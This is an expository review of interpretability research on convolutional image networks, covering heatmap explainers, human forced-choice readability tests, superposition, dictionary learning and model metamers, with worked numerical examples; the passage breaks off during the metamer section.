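# Can people's reading of explanations establish what a convolutional network relies on?

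## What convolutional networks compute and what explainers show

A convolutional network is an image model that slides small learned filters over its input, layer after layer, and combines the results into a prediction. Such networks label photographs, flag suspicious spots on mammograms and detect faults on production lines. A trained network is a very long list of numbers, and its owner cannot tell from them which patterns in an image drive its predictions. Researchers have therefore built explainers, procedures that turn the network's computation into a picture that a person must then interpret.

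*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explainer LIME, describes a classifier built to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier labelled a photograph of a husky "wolf", and LIME highlighted the patches of the photograph that counted most toward that label, in effect producing a coarse heatmap. The patches were snow. The classifier could depend on the snow itself or on the patches being white, bright or fairly smooth, though a viewer would most naturally conclude that it detects snow. A viewer also cannot tell from one picture whether the animal plays any part in the prediction, or whether the classifier will label every husky in winter a wolf.

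### From pixels to a score

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the same size, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the products, usually with a constant on top. Then it shifts the filter and repeats the sum. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, works through a one-row filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1. Three copies of that row make a 3-by-3 filter $F$, which can slide along a strip of image $P$:

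$$F=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&8&8&2\\1&2&9&8&2\\0&1&8&7&1\end{pmatrix}$$

At the left end, the filter covers the first three columns. The middle column has zero weights and adds nothing to the sum, which is (8 − 1) + (9 − 1) + (8 − 0) = 23. One step to the right, the sum is (8 − 1) + (8 − 2) + (7 − 1) = 19, and one step further it is (2 − 8) + (2 − 9) + (1 − 8) = −20. The result is high where the image goes from dark to bright, negative where it goes from bright to dark, and zero on an evenly lit patch, so this filter detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left.

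The number 23 is already not enough to recover the patch, because other patches would give the same result. One is a patch with a step of 23 in a single row and no contrast in the other two. Another is the original patch with every pixel brightened by the same amount.

The sums for all positions form an activation map, which shows how strongly one filter responds at each place. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps, or channels. A unit is one of these channels, and a feature is the input pattern that a unit, or a direction across several units, responds to. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero, so 23, 19, −20 becomes 23, 19, 0. The bright-to-dark edge that produced the −20 no longer appears in this unit's map, and later layers receive it only if another filter has detected it. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. If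 the neighbourhood spans all three positions, it keeps the 23, so the network retains the presence of an edge but loses some information about its location.

The next layer repeats all this with maps in place of pixels, and each of its filters covers every map at once. AlexNet, a 2012 network that was one of the first to show what the method could do, has 64 filters in its first layer, so each 5-by-5 filter in its second layer has 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights. Values in later layers also depend on a larger area of the image. In AlexNet, which takes images 224 pixels wide, a value in the second convolutional layer depends on a square 51 pixels wide, and a value in the fifth depends on a square 163 pixels wide. Early units can respond to little more than edges, colours and simple textures, while late ones can respond to an ear or to some mixture that has no name.

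After the last pooling step, AlexNet has 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers in all. Three fully connected layers turn these into 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, and finally 1,000 scores, one per category. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. AlexNet predicts the category with the highest score.

Training sets a network's weights, of which AlexNet has about 61 million. It starts from random values and, for each batch of labelled images, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels, it does not favour filters whose patterns people can name, and any feature people can read is a by-product. Inspecting the weights directly does not help either because, as Fong points out,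 there are too many.

Transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of an image, have replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). Convolutional networks are still used where labelled images are scarce, because their design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere. *X-Distill* (2026) gives medical diagnostics and manufacturing quality control as examples. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 115 used convolutional architectures and 25 used transformers, with some overlap. Hospitals also use convolutional networks on a large scale. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested Transpara, a commercial convolutional system, on the mammograms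 of 15,356 women in Germany. Of the 115 cancers, it detected ten that both radiologists had missed. The manufacturer says the same algorithm was used in the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, where screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Transpara highlights the regions it scores as suspicious, so radiologists already interpret such highlighted images as part of their job.

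### What reaches the viewer

A heatmap marks which parts of one image mattered for one prediction, usually as a colour overlay. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known explainers of this type, builds its overlay from a weighted sum of a late layer's feature maps.

Images of a feature show what activates one unit, regardless of the network's final prediction. They can be the real photographs that activate the unit most strongly, or synthetic images optimised to activate it, which are called feature visualizations.

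A concept name is a word or phrase, such as "striped" or "dog's ear", that a person or program attaches to a unit. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it omits the most because the unit may also respond to things the name does not cover.

A claim like "this classifier relies on snow" is thus the last of four steps. A feature responds to some pattern, an explainer renders part of that response, a person interprets the rendering, and that person makes the claim. Mistakes at different steps need different remedies. A better explainer does not help someone who misreads accurate pictures, and training people to read heatmaps is wasted effort if the heatmaps do not depend on the network.

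### Faithfulness and readability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes, whether or not anyone understands the explanation. Readability is whether a person interprets it correctly. Much of the literature contrasts faithfulness with plausibility instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes that contrast from Jacovi and Goldberg, who in 2020 defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility does not guarantee readability, because a viewer can find a picture convincing and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

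It is easy to produce an explanation that is faithful but unreadable, such as a printout of AlexNet's 61 million weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a less trivial example for language models. One program turns a model's internal state into text, and a second program reconstructs the state from that text. The text could be a private code of nonsense syllables that the second program can decode but a human reader can't understand.

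The opposite failure, in which a heatmap is easy to read but carries no information about what the network learned, is harder to notice. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some explainers produce the same output after the experimenter randomises the network's weights. A heatmap from such an explainer may still clearly trace the outline of a dog.

People can judge a faithful explanation to be poor because it doesn't sound like a good one. *CAuSE* (2025) presents a method for explaining classifiers that take pictures and text together. In one example, its explanation suggested that the classifier may have relied on the image being black and white, whereas real understanding of the scene would have depended on noticing the black clouds. An evaluation that rewards resemblance to human explanations would give this one a low score, even though it would be more useful than a human-like one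 to someone trying to find the fault in the classifier.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) measured these properties separately, in tests with controlled shortcuts, which are cues that let a classifier reach the right label for the wrong reason. One training method made classifiers more robust to changes in the shortcut and more likely to use the foreground, but the fidelity score of their explanations fell. Fidelity therefore did not follow from plausibility or good behaviour. The paper also cautions that a high fidelity score would show only that the explanation captures the model's current decision process, which may be a bad one.

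### Where and what

Even a faithful heatmap, read correctly, shows only a place in the image. A prediction's focus, meaning what it depends on, consists of both a place and a property at that place. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) observe in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that heatmap-type methods mostly address the "where" and often fall short on the "what".

The wolf classifier's makers knew more about it than any viewer could, because they had picked the training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Even so, *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the cue as "snow (or light background at the bottom)". The description in brackets may well be the better one, because the classifier took its input from the first pooling layer of a larger network, where the maps hold little beyond edges and colours. The two descriptions predict different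 labels for a husky on pale sand, which should come out as a wolf if the cue is brightness and as a husky if the cue is snow. The highlighted patches fit both descriptions.

Lehnen and colleagues show the mammogram of a 69-year-old woman on which only the Transpara software had flagged a region. The software classed the finding as a mass. Radiologists who then reviewed the same spot called it an architectural distortion, a term that in this study covered radiating lines with no mass at their centre. Tissue analysis confirmed an invasive cancer. The software and the radiologists agreed on the location but classified the finding differently, and the highlighted region alone would not have shown that difference.

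### Suggesting a hypothesis and establishing one

How much the missing "what" matters depends on how someone uses the explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes exploratory use, in which people start without a concrete hypothesis and form one from what they find, from confirmatory use, in which they start with a hypothesis and look for evidence for or against it. Most of the studies it surveyed tested exploratory use. But experts usually have an opinion before they see any explanation, so confirmatory use is probably more common in practice.

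The snow patches were useful for exploration because they suggested to viewers who had never thought about the background that the classifier might rely on it. The researchers confirmed this separately by running the classifier on 60 more photographs, where its answer followed the pale background regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Several authors would make this division of labour a rule. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) argues that explanations computed after training should be used to propose hypotheses, which other methods should then validate. It addresses business research, where people use a model's explanation to make claims about the world, and one of its concerns is that many different models can fit the same data. This concern matters less when the claim is about the network itself, because anyone can rerun the network on a changed image.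 *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which studies neural networks, similarly argues that an explanation can supply the intuition behind a hypothesis that other methods then test. It adds that looking over a few visualizations does not scale to the number of cases a robust check requires.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) leaves more room for explanations as evidence, under certain conditions. It holds that a network has no single correct explanation, so researchers should state what they are explaining and under which assumptions, report their uncertainty, and compare the result with a null case, such as the same analysis on a network with random weights. Twenty null runs can be enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21. This position is closer to that of stricter authors than it looks, because both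 require a test that the hypothesis could fail. If a heatmap would highlight the same patches whether the network relied on snow or brightness, it cannot show which cue the network used, however faithful it is.

The same standard applies to the common claim that features become unreadable in the deeper layers. This is an empirical claim, and its truth may depend on how readability is measured. In one test, people see examples of what drives a unit and then pick which of two new images also drives it, where guessing gives 50%. In other tests, they point to the pattern in a new image, describe it in words, or predict how covering part of the image will change the response. A feature might pass one of these tests and fail another, since people often recognise a texture they could not describe. The choice of what to test also matters. Colin and colleagues used the two-image task to compare single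 units with dictionary elements, which are directions across many units that an algorithm learns from a layer's activations. People did better with the dictionary elements, and the advantage grew with depth, so a layer that looks unreadable unit by unit may be much more readable along other directions.

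## Whether people can read the features, layer by layer

People must read a feature's images correctly before they can conclude from them that a classifier relies on, say, snow. Since 2021, several groups have measured how often people read such images correctly, using paid participants and hundreds of units. The results depend on which directions in a layer the groups test and how they ask the question.

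### The forced-choice test

Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2021, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran it on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). In each trial, participants see nine photographs that strongly activate one unit and nine that barely activate it. They also see two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and pick the one they think will activate the unit more. The instructions don't suggest what to look for, such as colour or shape.

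About 30 people judged each unit. If 30 people all guessed, 20 or more would be right about one time in twenty, so a single unit's score has to be well above 50% to be good evidence that people understood the unit. The score also overstates how many people understood it, because some of those who didn't will guess correctly. For example, if 60% of participants see the pattern and the other 40% guess, about half of the guessers will be right and the score will be about 80%.

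A high score shows that the unit's strongest images share something that people can recognise in a new image. It doesn't show what they recognise, because participants don't have to name it. One may choose correctly because of stripes and another because of zebras. The score also doesn't show whether the network makes much use of the unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) looks back on a decade of work on convolutional networks and notes that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance for the task.

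Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether scale makes units more readable and found that it made little difference. An improvement was plausible, because a larger network has more units and so less need to make each one respond to several patterns, and because models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's. The study covered 767 units in seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, a 2014 design with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and their training sets from about one million images to 400 million. Their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to about 85%. With photographs as examples, participants scored around 80% on all nine networks, and did no better on any of the modern ones than on GoogLeNet. A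 year later Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with an image-similarity program and found that, across 835 models, the more accurate ones tended to have less readable units.

Even the 80% overstates how well people can read the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with milder photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, scores dropped steeply. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. Units that people had read easily at the extremes did not reliably stay readable. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no sign that the units were responding to a different pattern in the milder photographs, which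 would have made the harder test unfair.

In an ordinary photograph, most units are well below their maximum activation, and the network relies on those lower values too when it computes its prediction. A person who understands the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore understand little of what the unit contributes on other images.

### Why one unit can respond to several patterns

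Some units are hard to read because the images that activate them most strongly have nothing in common. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns is called polysemantic. For example, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has units can store them as overlapping directions, so that features share units. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) treats this as compressing features so far that some information is lost. A toy case with five patterns and two units shows the benefits and drawbacks for the network.

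The two units can represent five patterns. If the units are the axes of a plane, each pattern can have its own direction, 72° from the next. Projecting the layer's activation onto a pattern's direction tests for that pattern. When only one pattern is present, at strength 1, the projection is 1 on its own direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on the two neighbouring directions, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on the remaining two. Subtracting 0.31 from each projection and applying ReLU leaves only the correct pattern, at 0.69.

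Now let two patterns that are not neighbours appear together. Each of their directions gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the subtraction wipes both out. The direction between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and survives. The readout now contains a pattern that is absent from the image and misses both of the patterns that are there. So the arrangement works only as long as patterns seldom occur together. (In this toy case the two units can go negative, which a unit after ReLU cannot, so the geometry in a real layer will differ.)

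Bereska and colleagues also point out that units can be polysemantic without superposition, although superposition always makes some units polysemantic. If a layer has as many units as patterns but the patterns' directions are rotated relative to the units, every unit will respond to a mixture of patterns, even though there are enough units for each pattern to have its own.

To tell how crowded a layer is, they first break its activations down into learned features and compute the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each. The effective number of features is then

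$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

and dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. Three features with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ count as about 2.8 effective features, since the rarer two count for less. In a layer of two units that makes 1.4 features per unit, and anything above 1 means that features must interfere.

### Learning a dictionary

Whatever made the units polysemantic, the remedy is to look for the patterns' own directions. Dictionary learning does this. One version, non-negative matrix factorisation, starts from a table $A$ of a layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

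$$A\approx ZD^{\top},\qquad Z\ge 0,\quad D\ge 0.$$

Each column of $D$ is a dictionary element, a fixed mixture of units. Each row of $Z$ lists how much of each element one image contains. The algorithm searches for the $Z$ and $D$, with no negative entries, whose product is closest to $A$.

Take a layer with two units, and three photographs. The first contains fur, the second a wheel, and the third a dog in a cart, with some of both:

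$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\6&12\\5&5\end{pmatrix}}_{A}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Z}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix}}_{D^{\top}}$$

The first unit (left column of $A$) has the value 6 for both the fur and the wheel. A participant who saw its strongest images would see furry animals and wheels together and could not say what they share. In the factorised form, fur is the direction (3, 1) and wheel is (2, 4). The first column of $Z$ scores the photographs by fur alone (2, 0 and 1), and the second scores them by wheel alone (0, 3 and 1). The layer's activations have not changed, but sorting photographs by element instead of by unit shows the participant more coherent images.

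This small example has as many patterns as units, so its units are polysemantic without superposition. It also has a second exact solution, in which each unit is its own element and $Z$ is a copy of $A$. Mathematically, that solution is as good as the one with fur and wheels. A real layer has many more units than the dictionary has elements, so the trivial solution is impossible and the algorithm has to find combinations that recur across images. People may not recognise those combinations, and only a test with people can show whether they do.

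Sparse autoencoders are the other common version. From a layer's activation vector $x$, a small network computes a code $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b)$ and from the code a reconstruction $x'=W_{\text{dec}}z$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many elements at once. The dictionary can be several times larger than the layer, so it has room for features that are truly in superposition.

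Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of that network. InceptionV1 has a well-known family of units that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations have no unit. Gorton found dictionary elements for several of the missing orientations. The network represented those curves across several units, so inspecting one unit at a time would not have revealed them. One of the double-curve units broke down mainly into two elements for single curves and a leftover element that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on using many elements, the leftover shrank and the single-curve elements grew, so how finely a unit splits depends partly on the researcher's choice of setting. Gorton checked the elements on images from their whole range of activation, which avoids the problem with looking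 only at extremes, but presents the results as examples and ran no test with participants.

Other work on convolutional networks has relied on automatic scores. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) found that, in an early layer of ResNet50, directions from a simple clustering method had more similar-looking top images than single units did. The study used an early layer because its similarity measure tracked human choices only there. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores each element of a smaller network, ResNet-18, by the share of its top images that belong to a single class. An element that responds to stripes on zebras, tigers and deckchairs would get a low score, although people could easily tell what it responds to.

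### Dictionary elements against units

In their comparison of units with dictionary elements, revised in March 2026, Colin and colleagues gave people the forced-choice test on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the older, simpler VGG16. They took 80 units from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16.

The researchers paired each unit with one dictionary element. They collected the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and ran CRAFT, a method built on non-negative matrix factorisation, on the whole layer's activations for those photographs. This gave ten elements, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest. They did not select the element that mattered most to the network's predictions because they had not chosen the units that way, and doing so would have biased the comparison. They preferred factorisation to sparse autoencoders because an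 autoencoder can learn directions with negative parts, which activations after ReLU never have, and because autoencoder results vary more with the training settings.

They also checked that the elements affect the network's decisions, since elements that are easy to read would be of little use otherwise. They estimated how sensitive the network's output is to each element and to the matching unit. There was no significant difference in ResNet50, and in VGG16 the output was slightly more sensitive to the elements.

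The study recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed it and passed the attention checks. Each participant saw only units or only elements. The first experiment copied the design of Zimmermann and colleagues on ResNet50, and participants scored 78.8% on units, fairly close to the 83% in the earlier study.

While going through the trials, the researchers noticed that participants could answer correctly without recognizing the feature. If a unit responds to fish scales, for example, its strongest images are all fish and its weakest may all be dogs, so a participant can choose the new fish without noticing the scales. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on ResNet50 in which the weakly activating images came, as far as possible, from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. When the 400 weakest photographs included too few from the right category, the researchers used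 a broader one, such as dogs in general instead of a single breed. A third experiment applied the same matching to VGG16.

| Experiment | Elements, % correct | Units, % correct | Correlation with depth, elements | Correlation with depth, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 83.5 | 78.8 | – | – |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 85.1 | 76.2 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| VGG16, categories matched | 81.5 | 77.1 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

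People scored higher on elements than on units each time, with 95% margins of about 1.5 points on the scores. If we again assume that people either see the pattern or guess at random, the middle row implies that about 70% saw it for elements and 52% for units. The gap also widened when the researchers matched the categories, whereas it should have narrowed if people had been reading the elements mainly by category.

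Comparing the two networks gives a different answer for elements than for units. On units there is no significant difference between ResNet50 and VGG16, while on elements ResNet50 is clearly more readable. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, and they support the explanation by measuring how close each element lies to a single unit. For an element $d$ in a layer of $p$ units, the measure is

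$$\frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1},$$

which equals 1 when the element is a single unit and 0 when it draws equally on all of them. The fur direction (3, 1) in the small example scores 0.36. ResNet50's elements averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45, so ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more units and a test of single units underrates it. A lower value would also result from a mere rotation, which makes this weaker evidence for superposition than for the practical point that rankings based on units can mislead. The 2023 finding that scale does not help was a finding about units, and nobody has rerun it on dictionary elements.

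### Whether deeper features are harder to read

None of the four correlations in the table supports the common claim that features become less readable with depth. Dictionary elements became more readable with depth in both networks, and units showed no significant trend after correction for multiple comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues had also found little relation between a unit's layer and its score in most of their networks. The exceptions were the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, where later layers were more readable than early ones.

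The effect is modest. A correlation of 0.35 or 0.38 means that depth accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation between elements, and many deep elements remained hard to read. It is also less certain that elements and units differ in how readability changes with depth. One correlation is significant and the other isn't, but the difference between them is not significant at the 0.05 level in either network if the two sets of about 80 are treated as independent samples (z ≈ 1.7 for ResNet50 and 1.0 for VGG16). A test that used the pairing of units with elements might find a significant difference.

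The rise may also reflect how well people recognise familiar objects. The last layers of a classifier have to separate categories, so an element there may have top images that all show, for example, school buses. People are very good at recognising a new school bus, so they would score well whether the element responds to the bus, to its yellow, or to black lettering on yellow. Matching the categories should have removed much of this advantage, but Colin and colleagues looked through the matched trials and judged that the matching had only partly worked. The claim that deep features are unreadable therefore has little support in these two networks, but the evidence that depth makes features easier to read comes from a test that can't fully separate reading a pattern from recognising a kind of object.

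The experiments also did not show that people can read a whole layer. They tested only one of each unit's ten elements, which was learned from the photographs that activated that unit most. The other nine may include noise or patterns that nobody would recognise.

### Passing the test without understanding the unit

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported a more basic problem with the forced-choice test. They took trials from the 2023 study and replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, ranked around 25,000th of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

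Participants probably answer by elimination. If the nine weakly activating photographs show corn and one of the two new photographs also does, the other one must be the answer. The participant has learned only that the unit is not a corn detector.

This bonus differs in size between networks, so their raw scores are not comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to each network's own baseline, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order. The conclusion that scale brought no large gain probably still holds, since all nine scores lay close together, but the order of those scores does not mean much.

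The control experiment covered only single units in the original design, so the baseline for dictionary elements is unknown. If it is higher than the baseline for units, some of the elements' advantage is spurious. The matched experiments suggest that this doesn't explain all of the advantage. Elimination works best when the weak images come from a different category than the strong ones. The matched experiments reduced that difference, and the elements' advantage on ResNet50 rose from 4.7 points to 8.9. It seems safe to say that people read these elements better than the units, but how much better is uncertain, and so is the share of elements that they read at all.

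### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't answer by elimination. Participants study nine photographs that strongly activate a dictionary element, heatmaps showing where the element is active in each photograph, and one synthetic image. In the first task, they click where they expect the element to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the element in a sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The tasks correspond to the "where" and the "what" of a prediction's focus.

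Scoring a click takes some care, because some elements are active in one small spot and others across half the image, where almost any click will do. The researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph and looked up the percentile rank $p$ of the clicked pixel. They also computed the rank $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's mean value, and set

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

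A click on a pixel of average activation thus scores 0.5 for every element and network, and a click on the peak scores 1. For example, if the mean lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25.

The paper calls 0.5 the chance level, which is slightly imprecise. Someone who clicked uniformly at random in the image would average 0.75 − 0.5$p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example. This average is lower for elements whose activity is more concentrated, so at least the formula doesn't inflate the scores of elements with small, sharp heatmaps.

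The first measure of the descriptions is how well each one fits the active regions of the photographs, as scored by a separate model that compares images with text. Mismatched descriptions average 0.19 on this measure. The second is how similar different people's descriptions of the same element are.

The study tested six vision transformers and no convolutional networks. It examined only each model's last internal layer, using elements from sparse autoencoders. Its results show how the tasks work but provide little evidence about convolutional networks or depth. It analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Click scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

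| Model | Trained on | Click score | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

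The four general-purpose models at the bottom all scored below ViT-B, the classifier of comparable size, on clicks and on both measures of description. The models ranked in largely the same order on both tasks. Accuracy on other vision tasks did not predict readability, which fits the 2023 result, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

People were most confident about DINOv2's elements, but DINOv2 came last on clicks and on agreement. Asking people only whether a feature makes sense to them therefore measures plausibility more than readability.

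Models did score higher on clicking (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six) and on description when their elements' activity was concentrated in small regions. Older data suggest that this relation may not hold for convolutional networks, where it would be useful because anyone can compute concentration without participants. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, in their 767 units, neither a localised peak in the activation map nor sparse activity reliably predicted a unit's score. The two studies differ in their networks and tasks, in whether they test units or elements, and in whether they compare units or whole models, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

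*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also tests whether dictionary elements are stable across training runs. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start and looked for a similar direction for each original element. Even with a lenient similarity threshold, they found one for 80% of the elements in ViT-B and only half in CLIP. Leaving out the unstable elements barely changed the click scores, so people read them about as well as the stable ones. An element's readability therefore doesn't prove that it is a fixed part of the network that would appear again in another run.

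### The middle layers

The most detailed ratings by depth also come from transformers. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated 640 displays per layer as readable, maybe readable or not readable. Each display showed either a unit or an element from a sparse autoencoder, and the raters did not know which. The raters were the researchers and, as a check on their bias, 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated elements as more readable than units in every layer and found the early and late layers easier to read than the middle ones.

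Some middle-layer elements responded to the gap between two objects, or to vanishing points. These are definite patterns, and people can see them once someone points them out, but few would think of them when looking at photographs that have nothing else in common. Unlike a polysemantic unit, such an element already represents one thing, so a better dictionary will not make it easier to recognize. More examples or a hint about what sort of thing to look for might help.

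How readable the early layers seem depends on the display. Their features looked unreadable until the display showed the exact patch of the image that activated them. If the researchers had shown only whole photographs, as many studies do, they would have concluded that early layers are harder to read than later ones. The caution about confidence also applies, since this study asked for ratings. A layer may have been rated low because its features feel obscure, even if people could have pointed to them correctly.

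Convolutional networks could have a similar dip that no one has noticed. The studies that looked at depth computed correlations, which detect a steady rise or fall. If readability is high at both ends and low in the middle, the correlation comes out near zero, and Zimmermann and colleagues found correlations near zero for most of their networks. Colin and colleagues tested about two units per layer in ResNet50, too few to show how readability changes with depth. The automated scoring of 835 models found that a layer's position influences how readable its units are, but that work concerned units, and it used a similarity program in place of participants in the same forced-choice test, which people can partly pass by elimination.

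The closest parallel, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), describes examples from five middle layers of that network. The synthetic images for the dictionary elements in these layers tended to be very abstract and hard to interpret, but real photographs at various levels of activation helped to make sense of them. Several elements responded to an animal on the left side of the picture, or to one facing right. Like the vanishing points, these patterns are easy to miss even though they are simple to state, because a viewer who sees nine dogs will think "dog" before noticing that they all face the same way. In the later of these layers, Bozoukov found elements for particular species, which are easier to name. This is roughly what a dip in readability in the middle layers would look like, but Bozoukov ran no test with participants, and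 no one seems to have tested layer by layer how well people can read a convolutional network's dictionary elements.

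## Features that respond to patterns people cannot recognise

The readability tests measure whether people can see what the photographs that strongly activate a feature have in common. They do not show what else would activate the feature just as much. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this for whole layers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They synthesised images that produce the same activations in a layer as a given photograph, then asked people what the images showed.

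They call such an image a model metamer. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both.

### Making a metamer

The researchers run a photograph through the network and record all of one layer's activations, $A$. They then take an image of faint random noise around mid-grey and compute its activations at the same layer, $A'$. Gradient descent adjusts the noise image's pixels, step by step, to shrink the mismatch

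$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert},$$

while the network's weights stay fixed. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps for each image.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a layer has a single unit, which adds the first pixel to twice the second. The natural image (8, 1) gives 8 + 2 = 10. Gradient descent starts from the noise image (5, 5), which gives 15, and changes the pixels until the unit's value is also 10. Because the second pixel counts double, gradient descent lowers it twice as fast as the first and arrives at the metamer (4, 3), which gives 4 + 6 = 10. The metamer's pixels differ by only 1, compared with 7 in the natural image, so most of the contrast is missing. Raising the first pixel by 2 and lowering the second by 1 doesn't change the unit's value, so gradient descent never moves the image in that direction, and along it the metamer is the same as the starting noise.

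AlexNet takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3) and has 9,216 left after its last pooling step. Any image can therefore be changed slightly in at least 141,312 independent directions with almost no effect on those 9,216 numbers. Some of this loss is desirable, since a network that recognises dogs should ignore a dog's exact pose. Researchers use metamers to test whether a layer also discards information that people need to recognise the object.

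Each layer computes only from what earlier layers pass on, so an image that matches a photograph at one layer also matches it at all later ones, including the final scores. In networks with shortcut connections, the researchers used only points where all the branches come together. They kept a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's better than chance, based on a million random pairs of images.

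### What people recognised

The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Participants in an earlier laboratory version got about 89% of the unaltered photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well.

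Feather and colleagues tested ten visual networks in their main experiments, five with one group of 22 people and five with another group of 21. Eight were convolutional: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101, CORnet-S, and three ResNet-type networks trained on larger datasets. The other two were vision transformers.

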